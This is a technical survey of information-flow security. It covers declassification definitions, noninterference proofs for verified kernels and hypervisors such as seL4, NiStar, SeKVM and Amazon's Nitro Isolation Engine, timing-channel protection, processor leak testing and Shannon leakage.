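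One way to comply is to have the author submit a question before any code touches the records. D checks and endorses the question, and trusted code computes the answer for D to declassify. The author still influences what comes out, but only through a question that D can inspect. A list of permitted answers, as in delimited release, could limit the result further. This design is reasonable for a database that answers a fixed set of queries, but it does not help an operator who wants to run arbitrary untrusted code on the records and publish its output.

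### Four checks on a definition

Definitions of declassification can be faulty. Suppose we call a program secure if, for any two runs, either the runs look alike to the attacker or at least one executes a declassify statement. A program that declassifies a harmless constant and then publishes every secret on the machine would count as secure.

Sabelfeld and Sands propose four principles for finding such faults.

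**Semantic consistency** means that replacing a part of the program that contains no declassification with an equivalent part should not change whether the program is secure. The principle rules out definitions that depend on how the code is written. Suppose a policy allows a secret h to leave only as f(h), and f returns its input unchanged. One definition that Sabelfeld and Sands examine accepts a program that outputs f(h) but rejects one that outputs h, although the two do the same thing. Under that definition, a compiler could turn a secure program into an insecure one by simplifying f(h) to h.

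**Conservativity** requires a definition to coincide with noninterference for programs that declassify nothing. A definition fails this requirement if it allows leaks in such programs or rejects harmless ones. Under one definition, "if h > h then public := 0" is insecure because a type system rejects it, even though the condition is never true and the program does nothing.

**Monotonicity of release** means that adding a declassify statement to a secure program should never make it insecure. Programmers expect each annotation to permit more, and this principle catches definitions under which it can permit less. Consider:

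```
if secret = 42 then public := declassify(public)
               else public := public
```

Suppose a program tests whether a secret is 42, and only one branch contains a statement annotated as a declassification. Neither branch changes anything, so the program is secure without the annotation. With the annotation, it is insecure under a version of intransitive noninterference by Mantel and Sands. That definition assumes that an attacker can see a declassification happen, whatever its content, so the attacker could learn whether the secret is 42.

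**Non-occlusion** means that a declassification should not hide other leaks. The definition at the start of this discussion, which Sabelfeld and Sands call "naive release", satisfies the other three principles but not this one. Delimited release also fails it. In the earlier program that publishes secret × secret, a declassify statement that never runs puts the square on the list, so delimited release allows the leak in the other branch.

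The table gives Sabelfeld and Sands's verdicts on some of the definitions:

| Definition | Semantic consistency | Conservativity | Monotonicity | Non-occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive release | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delimited release | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robust declassification | Yes, with a caveat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qualified robustness | Yes, with a caveat | Yes | Yes | No |
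| Mantel and Sands's intransitive noninterference | Yes, with a caveat | Yes | No | Yes |

These definitions assume an unusually strong attacker. Under robust declassification, for example, the attacker can see the program assign a public variable its own value. Adding or removing such an assignment can therefore change whether a program is robust, even though the two versions are equivalent in the ordinary sense.

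Naive release and delimited release have the same results when checked against the principles, even though only delimited release is useful. The principles are therefore better for finding faults in definitions than for ranking them. Sabelfeld and Sands do not require a definition to satisfy every principle, but they treat each failure as a sign of a possible vulnerability that needs an explanation.

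### Programs that never finish

Delimited release and robust declassification require the attacker's views to match only when both runs finish, which hostile code can exploit. If S loops forever whenever the records contain a certain diagnosis, D receives nothing and W can infer that the diagnosis is present. One run may leak only one bit, but a system that automatically restarts a stuck program lets the attacker repeat the attack to learn more.

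*Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (Cecchetti, 2025) uses a phone app that shows nearby attractions to illustrate the problem. The phone looks up the user's exact location and general region, then runs code from the app's supplier to build the map. The supplier's server may learn the region but not the location. The location lookup can hang where the signal is poor, which reveals a little about where the user is. The supplier's code can also hang, perhaps because it is written to loop forever when the user is at a particular address.

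Cecchetti wants to allow the first kind of leak, which the supplier cannot influence, and forbid the second. Forbidding both would break the app, though according to Cecchetti this was the only way of enforcing the stricter form of robustness that Askarov and Myers suggested in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011). Allowing both would let the supplier's trick work.

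The solution first separates what a program reveals through the content of its output from what it reveals by continuing or stopping. A program has "leakage-free progress" if the events an observer has seen so far determine whether there will be another. A program that prints its secret and stops has this property, because it leaks only through content. A program that loops forever if the secret is 1, and otherwise prints "done", lacks it, because whether anything is printed depends on the secret. Cecchetti proves that a program satisfies the strict form of noninterference, which takes endless runs into account, if and only if it satisfies the usual lenient form and has leakage-free progress.

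Robust declassification splits in the same way. Its progress condition requires that an attacker cannot influence what the program reveals through whether it continues or stops. This condition and the matching one for endorsement together make up "nonmalleable progress leakage".

To enforce this, a type system tracks which data may affect whether each command finishes. An instruction called pdown releases the fact that a command has finished. The type system permits it only if everyone who could have influenced that fact may read data with the same label as the fact. In the app, the phone's code can use pdown after looking up the location. The supplier's code cannot use it after a loop that depends on the location, because the supplier influences the loop but may not know the location. The same rule stops S from signalling through an endless loop that depends on the records.

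The main theorem states that a program has nonmalleable information flow, even when endless runs count, if the type system accepts it and the label on whether the whole program finishes passes the same test. Other theorems concern an algorithm that inserts the pdown instructions automatically. It finds a secure placement whenever one exists, and removing any instruction it inserts without adding another makes the type system reject the program. Cecchetti checked all the theorems with the proof assistant Rocq. The language they cover is small and has no instructions for declassifying or endorsing ordinary data, so combining both kinds of release in one proven system remains to be done.

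### Combining verified parts

The author of a software library cannot test it with every program that will ever use it. It would help if a program made of secure parts were always secure. Definitions of "where" declassification have lacked this property for languages in which programs can store functions and pass them to other functions. Menz, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional security definitions for higher-order where declassification*, show why with a function that ignores its argument:

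```
f(x):   public := secret
```

Earlier definitions count every function as secure, since a function does nothing until someone calls it. Under these definitions, a function f can count as both a secure function and a secure argument even though the call f(f) leaks a secret.

Menz and colleagues instead treat two functions as indistinguishable only if they behave indistinguishably when given indistinguishable arguments. A function is secure if it is indistinguishable from itself when the secrets differ. This test rejects f before anyone calls it.

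Their language controls releases with locks. In one example, a conference's software labels each accepted paper so that the public may see it only while a lock called "published" is open. The programmer writes "open published in ..." around the code that may release papers, and the lock closes when that code ends.

After a legitimate release, two runs that began with different secrets may behave differently, because the program can now act on public information. A definition can therefore compare them only up to some point. Menz and colleagues end the comparison at a "relevant declassification", a step at which the attacker sees different things in the two runs while a lock that the attacker cannot open is open in both.

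Stopping there might seem to hide any later leak, as in this program, whose second line is illegitimate:

```
open lock in public1 := secret1
public2 := secret2
```

If secret1 differs between the two runs, the comparison ends at the first line. But the definition considers all pairs of starting states. In some of them, secret1 is 1 in both runs, while secret2 is 2 in one and 0 in the other. The attacker then sees the same value in both runs at the first line, so the comparison continues, and the different values at the second line reveal the leak.

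Menz and colleagues prove that every program their type system accepts is secure by this definition. They also prove that each typing rule remains valid when the parts it combines have been proved secure by other means. An engineer can therefore let the type system check most of a program and prove the rest by hand. A manual proof could cover, for example, a function that sets a shipping cost based on a customer's secret address and then publicly records that it has set a cost. The record is the same for every address, so the function leaks nothing, but most type systems would reject it because the public write happens inside a branch that depends on a secret.

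Menz and colleagues took their locks from an earlier system, Flow Locks. They also prove that any program that is secure by their definition is secure by the Flow Locks definition, as long as the program does not store functions in memory.

The type system checks that a lock is open, but not that the programmer had a good reason to open it, so the conference's programmer could open "published" before the committee has decided. The definition also doesn't cover runs that never end, so a program that satisfies it can still leak a secret by failing to finish.

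## How verified kernels and hypervisors state isolation

An operating-system kernel isolates programs from one another, and a hypervisor does the same for virtual machines on one computer. Some of these systems have machine-checked proofs of that isolation. In 2020, Nelson and colleagues compared eleven verified systems, from kernels to a file system, and found four kinds of specification under the name "noninterference". One of them is nonleakage, which requires hiding the data a domain holds but not the fact that it acted.

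### Nonleakage

Noninterference compares two traces that begin in the same state. Nonleakage, which von Oheimb introduced, compares two states from which the machine carries out the same trace:

```
For every trace α, every domain u and all states s and t:
if    s ≈v t for every v in sources(α, u),
then  run(s, α) ≈u run(t, α).
```

As in the definitions for intransitive policies, sources(α, u) contains u and every domain that may influence u during the trace α. If two states differ only in what domains outside this set hold, u must not be able to tell after α which of the two the system started in.

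| What happens | Noninterference | Nonleakage |
|---|---|---|
| N can count S's system calls | Forbids it | Allows it |
| S can read a key that was in memory from the start | Allows it | Forbids it |

The shared pool of 8 memory pages violated noninterference because N's request for 4 pages failed after S had taken 5. The pool satisfies nonleakage if the number of free pages is public, meaning that every domain's view includes it. Two states that look the same to N then have the same number of free pages. Nonleakage compares runs with the same requests from two such states, so the numbers stay equal and N gets the same answers in both runs.

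This would be a poor guarantee if S could read a secret and then request 5 pages or none depending on the secret. Whether nonleakage rules that out depends on what the model treats as an action. If the trace lists "S requests 5 pages", the request is the same in both runs by assumption, and the definition does not detect the leak. The model of the seL4 kernel has no such labels, and a step is whatever the running program does next, which depends on the program's memory. Two states with different secrets in S's memory can then lead to different requests and different numbers of free pages, so the pool violates nonleakage. Murray and colleagues explain that their version lets isolated parties learn only how many steps the others have taken.

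### Four kinds of specification

Some developers prove a statement about whole traces. Others use the unwinding conditions themselves as the specification.

| Specification | Systems |
|---|---|
| Noninterference | PROSPER, Reflex, Block Access Controller, NiStar |
| Nonleakage | seL4, Ironclad Apps |
| Output consistency and step consistency | CertiKOS, SFSCQ, Komodo |
| Output consistency, weak step consistency and local respect | Later ports of CertiKOS and Komodo |

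The conditions in the last row imply both noninterference and nonleakage. For nonleakage, the proof needs a condition called step respect:

```
Step respect:   if not dom(a) ⇝ u and s ≈u t,  then step(s, a) ≈u step(t, a)
```

A forbidden domain may change what u sees, as long as it makes the same change in both states. Local respect implies this condition, because if a doesn't change u's view, then to u, step(s, a) looks like s, s looks like t, and t looks like step(t, a), so step(s, a) looks like step(t, a).

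Output consistency and step consistency imply nonleakage but not noninterference, because they do not prevent a domain from visibly affecting another domain it is forbidden to influence. This gap allowed Komodo's operating system to overwrite an enclave with zeros.

The weaker specifications may be deliberate. The developers of the file system SFSCQ wanted to hide the contents of files, but not their existence or length, so noninterference would have been too strict. PROSPER is a small kernel for ARM processors that runs two partitions on one machine. Its main theorem is stronger than any of the four specifications might suggest. According to *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026), the theorem is that the real system is equivalent to an ideal model in which the security requirements hold by construction. PROSPER's developers proved noninterference only as a check on that theorem, for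 two partitions that do not communicate.

What one "action" covers also varies between proofs. In the original CertiKOS proof, an action can begin when a process gives up the processor, include any number of system calls by other processes, and end when the first process runs again. The theorem compares that process's view at the beginning and end. In the later ports, an action is one system call, so the conditions apply at every call.

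### The seL4 theorem

seL4 can serve as a separation kernel, which divides a machine into partitions that communicate only through chosen channels. Each partition contains programs, their memory and the kernel objects that they use. When the machine starts, an initial program with complete authority creates the partitions, distributes the capabilities and destroys itself.

The theorem that Murray and colleagues published in 2013 applies from then on. They assume that all code in the partitions is hostile and colluding, and that the attacker knows everything about the system, including its configuration and code, except the contents of other partitions.

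The information-flow policy comes from the same graph of authority as seL4's integrity theorem. Suppose D has Read authority over S, and no other authority connects them. D can learn about itself and S, so both belong to D's "extent". S's extent is only S. One partition has an arrow to another if it can change anything in the other's extent. S can change its own memory, which D can read, so S ⇝ D. D can't change anything in S's extent, so there is no arrow from D to S.

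The scheduler, which decides which partition runs next, is a separate domain with an arrow to every partition. These arrows are unavoidable because the scheduler affects a partition by running it. No partition has an arrow to the scheduler, because if S had one, the policy would allow information to flow from S through the scheduler to N.

To enforce this, Murray and colleagues added a scheduler that runs the partitions in a fixed order for fixed lengths of time. Priorities affect only which thread runs within a partition. NiKOS, a small kernel that Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues verified, has a looser policy that allows information to flow both ways between the scheduler and every process, so processes may communicate through the scheduler but not directly.

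In simplified form, the seL4 theorem is:

Suppose that, when the initial program has finished, the kernel's internal invariants hold, all authority lies within a well-formed graph, only the timer interrupt is enabled, and every capability that crosses a partition boundary has a permanent spare copy.

Then for every partition p, every number n and all reachable states s and t:
if    s and t look alike to the scheduler
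      and to every partition in sources(n, s, p),
then  after n steps from each, the resulting states look alike to p.
```

Here sources depends on the state s because the state determines which partition is running, and therefore whose step comes next.

A purge-based definition would not suit this system because it would prevent N from receiving the information that S has run, even though the policy allows N to receive the whole schedule. The schedule fixes how long each partition runs, so the scheduler's state always shows how many steps each one has taken, and the policy allows information to flow from the scheduler to every partition.

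A step in the theorem is everything one partition does between two ticks of the timer. Murray and colleagues first used a model with shorter steps, in which a long system call could leak information. During such a call the kernel occasionally checks for interrupts, and the number of checks depends on the caller's data. Each check advances a position in a list of interrupts. Every partition may read this position as a rough clock, so it could reveal something about the data. On the real machine, however, no other partition can read the clock until after the next tick, when its position no longer depends on what the caller did. Combining the short steps into one removes this apparent leak from the model.

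### Proving it one step at a time

The unwinding condition for this version of nonleakage is:

```
If    s and t look alike to p and to the scheduler,
      and also to the running partition if it has an arrow to p,
then  the states one step later look alike to p.
```

Murray and colleagues report that the condition is equivalent to nonleakage, and their proof of it splits into three cases.

If p is an ordinary partition and the running partition has no arrow to it, the earlier integrity theorem shows that p's contents do not change. If p is the scheduler, only the clock's position changes. It advances to the next tick from both states, so the two states still look alike.

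The remaining case, in which the running partition has an arrow to p, took most of the proof effort. Because p may be the running partition itself, the researchers had to show that a system call reveals only information the caller is allowed to have. Sending a message was among the hardest operations. When S sends a notification to D through an endpoint, the kernel has to read the endpoint to find out whether a thread of D is waiting there, but D has no arrow to S. The researchers therefore had to prove that the result visible to S is the same for every possible state of the endpoint. seL4 also has synchronous endpoints, where the sender waits for the receiver. These unavoidably carry information both ways, so the policy has to include arrows in both directions.

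A switch between partitions needs a similar argument. On ARM processors, seL4 stores data about the current thread in one page of memory that all threads share, and rewrites that page when another thread starts running. Murray and colleagues had to prove that nothing from the old partition remains in the page or in the processor's registers.

They proved this about an abstract specification of 4,970 lines, then transferred the result to the C code using the earlier proof that the code refines the specification. Refinement can break security if a specification leaves choices open, so their definition rules out open choices that a program can observe. The original specification had several, and the C code made each one using data in the kernel's memory that the specification did not mention, so the choice might have revealed that data. The researchers rewrote the specification to describe how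 the kernel chooses and repaired the older proofs to match.

This rewriting took about 23 of the project's roughly 51 person-months, the security proofs took 26, and the new scheduler took two. The information-flow proof is 27,756 lines long and covers 8,830 lines of C. By contrast, a machine-checked proof for INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial separation kernel, covered a handwritten model of the code, and only an informal argument connected the two.

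### Deletion and the other exclusions

The proof exposed a channel that people who had worked on seL4 for years had not considered. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears. Suppose that S and D each hold a capability to the same endpoint, and that the policy allows S ⇝ D but not D ⇝ S. When S deletes its capability, the kernel's behaviour depends on whether D still has one:

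| D's capability | What happens when S deletes its own |
|---|---|
| D has kept it | The endpoint remains |
| D has already deleted it | The kernel deletes the endpoint too |

D could send S a bit by keeping or deleting its capability. Murray and colleagues left the deletion code as it was and added the theorem's fourth assumption. Before the partitions start, the initial program puts a copy of every boundary-crossing capability in a container that no partition can access, so no partition can delete the last copy. The drawback is that channels between partitions are static, because a partition can never destroy one.

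The third assumption is needed for a similar reason. seL4 does not isolate one partition's device interrupts from another's, so the theorem requires the initial program to disable all of them except the timer's. Drivers then have to poll their devices. Murray and colleagues note that this is common in separation kernels.

The most severe restriction concerns direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes memory without going through the processor. A program in S that controlled such a device could make it copy the host's key, and the kernel could not prevent it. The hardware model has no DMA, so the theorem does not cover machines that use it. Murray and colleagues thought that IOMMUs, hardware units that check devices' memory accesses, might allow them to relax the restriction later.

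They also assume that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly code are correct, and the model has only one processor. If the hardware model is wrong, the system could leak information despite a correct proof. For example, if engineers moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads, and forgot to clear them at a switch, S could leave a message there for N. The proof might still succeed because the model would not include those registers. The theorem also does not cover timing channels.

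The 2013 result applied to 32-bit ARM processors. According to a later announcement on the seL4 forum, the company Proofcraft has completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit ARM.

### Three ways to handle deliberate release

A strict isolation theorem is false for any system that deliberately releases a secret, so its developers have to change either the system covered by the theorem or the theorem itself. Nelson and colleagues describe three approaches.

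**Leaving the declassifier outside the theorem.** An Ironclad application reads from the network, computes with a secret key and writes to the network. It may need to publish a signature, which depends on the key. Its developers proved two statements:

- The input to the declassifier depends only on what came from the network.
- The output to the network depends only on what came from the network and on the declassifier's output.

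Neither statement covers the declassifier, which has a separate proof that it computes the right function. This keeps the isolation theorem simple, but someone must carefully separate the declassifier from the rest of the system. A mistake in the declassifier's specification would not violate either statement.

The approach works well for signatures because the message is public and trusted code applies the key. In the running example, D receives a result that S computed from confidential records, so the first statement would be false, though the second could still hold.

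**Adding exceptions for particular operations.** SFSCQ's chown operation gives a file to another user. If two states differ only in the contents of a file that belongs to Alice, and Bob cannot read that file, the states look alike to him. Once Alice gives him the file, he can read it and tell the states apart, which violates step consistency.

SFSCQ weakens the condition only for chown. For Bob's view, the condition still applies unless chown makes Bob the owner of a file whose contents differ between the two states.

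Komodo has the same problem when an enclave finishes and returns a value to the operating system. Two states with different secrets in the enclave may produce different values. Komodo adds axioms about the states at exit so that the returned value does not count as a leak in the proof.

Exceptions leave the policy as simple as before, but people have to audit each one. They also weaken the connection between single steps and whole traces. An unwinding proof shows that if two states look alike to Bob before a step, they still look alike to him afterward. After an exempt chown, the states may look different to Bob, and the conditions then require nothing of later steps. Nelson and colleagues point out that the remaining conditions no longer imply a theorem about traces.

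seL4 and NiStar use intransitive policies that allow for a downgrader, as the running example does, so their theorems also cover traces in which the downgrader releases information. According to Nelson and colleagues, the right policy can be difficult to find, and the theorem is less intuitive. The theorem also doesn't restrict what the downgrader releases.

### NiStar's labels

seL4's policy stays fixed after start-up. NiStar instead attaches labels to threads, memory pages and other objects, and derives the policy from the labels. A label consists of three sets of tags, for secrecy, integrity and ownership. Information may flow from object 1 to object 2 if both of these conditions hold:

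```
secrecy1 − owned1     ⊆  secrecy2 ∪ owned2
integrity2 − owned2   ⊆  integrity1 ∪ owned1
```

The minus sign removes the tags in the second set from the first. A secrecy tag marks data that needs protection, and an object that owns the tag may pass such data on without it. Suppose that r is the tag for the confidential records:

| Domain | Secrecy | Owned |
|---|---|---|
| S | {r} | { } |
| D | {r} | {r} |
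| W | { } | { } |

S may not send to W, because r is missing from W's sets. S may send to D, which has r. D may send to W because D owns r, which leaves the left side of the first condition empty. These labels would also let W send data to S, which the policy in the running example forbids. An integrity tag that S requires and W lacks would block that flow.

Labels that change while a system runs can carry information. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues describe a system that marks a thread as "tainted" as soon as it receives data from a tainted thread. A tainted thread can use this rule to leak a secret bit to an untainted one. The untainted thread starts an untainted helper. The tainted thread sends data to the helper if the bit is 1 and does nothing if it is 0. If the helper is still untainted, it then sends a message to the first untainted thread. Whether the message arrives reveals the bit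 to that thread, which remains untainted.

The developers of NiStar used their tool Nickel to look for such channels. They gave it a policy, a specification of every system call, an invariant, and a relation that defines which states look alike to each domain. Nickel turned the unwinding conditions into formulas and passed them to a solver. If a condition fails, the tool produces a pair of states and the operation that distinguishes them. The developers then have to determine whether they found a leak or chose a bad invariant or relation. They also need to check the policy independently, since Nickel would accept a system that satisfies a carelessly written one, but any invariant and relation that satisfy the conditions are enough to prove noninterference.

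NiStar and seL4 both forbid flows from ordinary domains to the scheduler, but NiStar has no fixed timetable. Its programs allocate time slices themselves, and the kernel checks each allocation against the labels.

Error messages can also leak information. If a system call returns "does not exist" for a free page and "access denied" for a page that another thread is using, S can signal to N by taking the page or leaving it free. To prevent this, NiStar's system calls check as early as possible whether the caller may have information about the object, and return detailed errors only if that check succeeds.

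### A hypervisor with masked releases

SeKVM, a version of the Linux hypervisor KVM, handles release through encryption. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) split KVM into a verified core of about 3,800 lines, which controls every access to a virtual machine's data, and a much larger set of untrusted services. The services still have to carry that data to disks and networks, so a virtual machine encrypts it first.

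Strict noninterference forbids releasing even encrypted data, because the encrypted data depends on the original. Li and colleagues therefore replaced the encrypted data in the specification with a number from a "data oracle". The number depends only on the reader's state, so the reader learns nothing about the virtual machine from it. They could then prove strict noninterference for everything else.

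The mask is safe only if the real data reveals no more than the number that replaces it. If a specification replaced unencrypted records with an oracle's number, the proof would miss the leak. Li and colleagues also assume that no virtual machine reveals its own private data, on purpose or by accident. Their theorem covers the protection of one customer's machine from other customers and from the services, but it does not cover S, which may try to send out what it has read.

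SeKVM's proof covers machines with several processors, where a leak can last for only a moment. Li and colleagues give an example in which the hypervisor updates the table that maps a virtual machine's memory to physical pages:

1. The hypervisor locks the table.
2. Because of a bug, it maps an address to a page that belongs to another virtual machine.
3. It corrects the entry and unlocks the table.

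The lock restricts software on other processors but not the memory hardware, so between the second and third steps the virtual machine could read the other virtual machine's page from a second processor. A proof that treats the whole update as one step misses this because the final table is correct. Li and colleagues' method does not allow a specification to hide intermediate changes that another processor could see.

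*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* states that this method works only for policies of strict isolation, and extends it to intransitive policies. The extended method matches each step of the program either with a step of the specification that has the same permissions or with no visible change. In one example, a program that sends messages between threads adds 1 to a counter of attempts before checking the policy, then subtracts 1 if the policy forbids the message. The recipient, on another processor, can see the counter rise and fall, so even a refused message sends a signal. Using the method, the researchers found that two covert channels already known in ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft software, also exist in its multiprocessor version, and they proved a revised design secure.

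### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services has put a verified isolation component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, into commercial use. It runs beneath the company's main hypervisor on cloud servers with Graviton5 processors. The main hypervisor still creates virtual machines, schedules them and assigns their resources, but it no longer has direct access to customers' data. For any operation that touches a virtual machine's state, it must send a request to the engine, which checks each request before performing the operation.

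Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes a design that separates policy from enforcement. The part that enforces isolation is small enough to verify, and its developers wrote it for verification from the start, in a restricted form of Rust.

Mulligan's *Nitro Isolation Engine* reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in December 2025. The total had reached about 330,000 when Chong, Dockins and colleagues presented the project at a 2026 conference. The proofs establish that the code behaves as specified, always finishes each operation and has no memory errors. Separate theorems for confidentiality and integrity establish isolation.

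The confidentiality theorem is a form of step consistency that makes allowance for "permitted declassification flows". A condition with such an allowance could take this form, where released(s, a) is the information that the policy lets action a reveal in state s:

```
If    s ≈u t and released(s, a) = released(t, a),
then  step(s, a) ≈u step(t, a).
```

As in delimited release, the theorem's strength then depends on what counts as released. An observer could learn little beyond the details of a virtual machine's own requests if the list contained only those details, but the theorem would protect nothing if the list contained all of the machine's memory.

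Mulligan describes the permitted flows as declassified information that leaves a guest (a customer's virtual machine). Chong and colleagues mention the same allowance, as does the description of a tutorial at PLDI 2026, a programming languages conference. None of these accounts lists the flows. Amazon Science refers readers to a white paper for the proof's scope and assumptions.

The integrity theorem states that operations on one virtual machine do not change the private state of any other. Mulligan calls this a safety property. The theorem closes the gap that Komodo's original specification left.

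Saidi notes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs.

The proofs do not yet cover the whole engine. Chong and colleagues list the following as verified:

- the main requests for managing virtual machines
- power management for guests
- various utility requests
- part of the handling of aborts, which occur when a memory access or instruction fails

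They name two functions still to come: the management of PCI devices, such as network cards and disks that connect directly to the machine, and the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers interrupts to guests. seL4's 2013 theorem also left out most device behavior by assuming that devices could not access memory directly or interrupt the partitions.

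## Timing leaks and the measurement of leakage in bits

The model behind the seL4 theorem includes timer ticks, but not how long anything takes between them. Because the theorem covers only the observations in its model, the proof still holds if S's work slows N down without changing any value that N can read, even though a program on the real machine can measure the delay.

Murray and colleagues name two leaks of this kind. The partitions share caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data, so one partition's activity affects how quickly the next one runs. The kernel also interrupts a system call only at a safe stopping point, so a partition can overrun its time slice and make the next one start late.

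The kernel could clear the caches at every switch or divide them among the partitions, and it could refuse system calls near the end of a slice. These measures all lower performance, so Murray and colleagues left the choice to the people who deploy the system. On ordinary modern hardware, they expected the measures to reduce the bandwidth of timing channels but not to close them all.

### Time protection

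The group that developed seL4 has since worked on "time protection", a set of operating-system mechanisms against timing channels. The kernel divides whatever hardware it can between domains and resets the rest whenever it switches domains. A reset can take longer if the previous domain left more to clear, so the kernel always waits for the longest time a reset could need. Each domain also gets its own copy of the kernel, because even shared kernel code leaves traces in a cache.

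According to the Trustworthy Systems project page *Time Protection*, complete protection against timing leaks is impossible on present hardware because mainstream processors contain some internal state that no instruction can reset. Researchers at ETH Zurich have therefore extended an open-source RISC-V processor with an instruction that resets this state.

Timing is also difficult to handle in a proof because it depends on the exact order in which a program uses memory, and manufacturers deliberately leave much of that order unspecified. In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) replace the unknown sequence with a set of all the addresses that a domain might touch, and reason about every possible sequence within that set. They prove that a system has time protection if an already secure kernel model keeps each set inside the right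 domain's share of memory and the hardware meets certain requirements. The set may be larger than necessary, as long as it stays inside that share.

The proof that seL4 meets the condition was still unfinished in September 2026. Sison (2026) reported in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that adding the sets of touched addresses to the kernel's specification had broken existing proofs in more than 685 places, not counting those the team had already repaired. Many of these proofs relied on parts of the kernel's state staying the same, but the sets keep changing. The team has since changed its approach.

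The 2023 theorem also assumes a single processor core and no communication between domains, so it does not cover the arrow S ⇝ D in the running example. To deliver a message from S, the kernel must write to D's memory, and the time this takes can depend on what D has been doing. S could therefore learn something about D by timing the messages it sends, although the policy has no arrow from D to S.

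### Isolation defined by separate machines

Hardware designers can instead build isolation into the processor and prove it there. Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues (2024), in *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, did this for a RISC-V design with two pipelined cores, which work on several instructions at once. The design runs enclaves that each have their own memory. In simplified form, the definition for enclaves that stay on their cores is:

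```
There are separate machines, each started with one enclave's data,
such that for every possible behaviour of the outside world,
their combined output matches the shared machine's output
in every clock cycle.
```

Suppose N's output came one cycle late whenever a certain bit in S's memory was 1. A separate machine for N would not contain that bit, so it could not be late in exactly those cases. No choice of separate machines would match the shared one, so the design would not meet the definition. The definition is not tied to caches or any other particular source of delay, so it also rules out leaks that nobody has discovered. It does not fix the speed of the separate machines, so designers are free to change the processor.

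The definition treats replacing one enclave with another on a core as throwing away the old machine and starting a new one. The new machine may receive only the new enclave's memory, the contents of the core's registers and the number of cycles so far. The real processor therefore has to finish or discard any work in progress and purge any other state that could affect later timing. While both cores are running, each gets fixed turns to use main memory, whether or not it needs them.

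The specification is about 280 lines long and the proof about 13,000. Lau and colleagues had to prove only that each enclave gets the same results at the same times as it would if it ran alone, not that the processor computes correct results. Adding a better branch predictor, which guesses the program's next instructions, took about a day and required no change to the specification or the main proof. Adding caches took three to four weeks.

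They also describe a flawed way to clear a cache quickly, which is to number the switches between enclaves and treat any entry with an old number as empty. The counter has limited space and eventually restarts from zero, at which point some very old entries count as current. Tests might never run long enough to reveal this, but the design would fail the proof.

The guarantee still allows any leak that would be possible between separate computers. For example, S could encode a record in the delays between its messages to the outside world. An enclave may also be able to tell that another is running, because it cannot start while the other holds memory it needs. The time a purge takes can also reveal something about the old enclave. Making every purge take the same time would prevent this last leak, but might slow the system unacceptably.

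A trusted program can leak a secret through its own timing even when it has a machine to itself. Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, address this with a "leakage contract", a list of the events that may affect a program's timing. Their contract includes the memory addresses a program uses, the branches it takes and the inputs to instructions whose duration varies. A multiplier that is faster when one input is zero, for instance, may reveal whether an input is zero but nothing else about it. The processor must satisfy this condition:

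```
For any fixed public data:
if    the events on the list are the same for every secret,
then  the timing of every clock cycle is the same for every secret.
```

They proved a version of this condition that also covers interrupts and outside inputs, for a pipelined processor that starts some instructions before it is certain to need them. They then combined this result with a verified check of a Salsa20 cipher program to get a single theorem about the hardware and software together. Such a theorem could protect K if trusted code handles the key carefully. It does not constrain S, whose author can deliberately make the listed events depend on the records.

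### Testing processors without a proof

Most sandboxes run on commercial processors whose internal designs are secret. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that tests such processors from the outside. Its "actors" can be virtual machines, ordinary programs or the operating system's kernel. One actor, the attacker, measures traces that another, the victim, leaves in the hardware.

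Strict noninterference would require the attacker's measurements to be independent of the victim's data. Real systems do not provide this. Linux, for example, does not clear the caches when it returns from a system call, so a program can learn which addresses the kernel has just used. The researchers therefore permit the victim to leak its memory addresses and the path it takes through its code. For two runs of the same programs from the same internal state of the processor, the condition is:

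```
If    the attacker's data are the same in both runs
and   the victim's permitted leaks are the same in both runs,
then  the attacker's measurements are the same in both runs.
```

Like delimited release, this excuses any difference that the policy allows the attacker to learn.

The tool fills a template with random instructions for each actor and runs the resulting program with 50 random inputs. It also runs the program in an emulator, which records the permitted leaks. If two inputs produce the same permitted leaks but different measurements on the real processor, the tool has found a possible violation.

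Measurements vary from run to run even with identical inputs, so the tool compares samples statistically. It starts with 15 measurements per input. If the samples differ, it repeats the comparison with larger samples, up to 320 measurements, and reports a violation only if the difference persists.

Oleksenko and colleagues tested three Intel and three AMD processors with almost 30 million programs and over 20 billion measurements, which took 88 machine-days. Their tool found all six known types of leak that could occur in these tests and four new ones, with only two false alarms.

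Two of the new leaks affected a recent AMD processor. One let a virtual machine infer data that another virtual machine had recently used, which is the flow from S to N forbidden in the running example. The other let an ordinary program infer values that the kernel had recently stored. AMD has published mitigations for both. The remaining two exposed values in protected registers that are not normally sensitive, and AMD does not plan to fix them. They still contradict AMD's earlier claim that its processors were not vulnerable to leaks of this type.

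The tool can also test repairs. It showed that an early Linux patch for a known leak did not work. Reviewers had already caught this shortly before the patch would have entered mainline Linux.

The tool can also miss leaks. When the researchers repeated their successful searches with new random programs, the tool missed the violation in 4% of cases. It does not yet support actors that share memory, and the tests did not cover attacks that manipulate the processor's branch predictions.

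### Two measures of leakage

When a leak can't be removed, somebody has to judge whether it is small enough. Let X be the secret, Y what the observer sees, and p(x) the probability that the secret is x. Shannon entropy measures uncertainty about the secret in bits:

```
H(X)  =  the sum over all x of  p(x) · log2(1 / p(x))
```

If the secret X is equally likely to have any of n values, its entropy is log2(n) bits. A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so its entropy is about 13.29 bits. H(X | Y) is the average entropy of X that remains after the observer sees the output Y.

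```
Shannon leakage  =  H(X) − H(X | Y)
```

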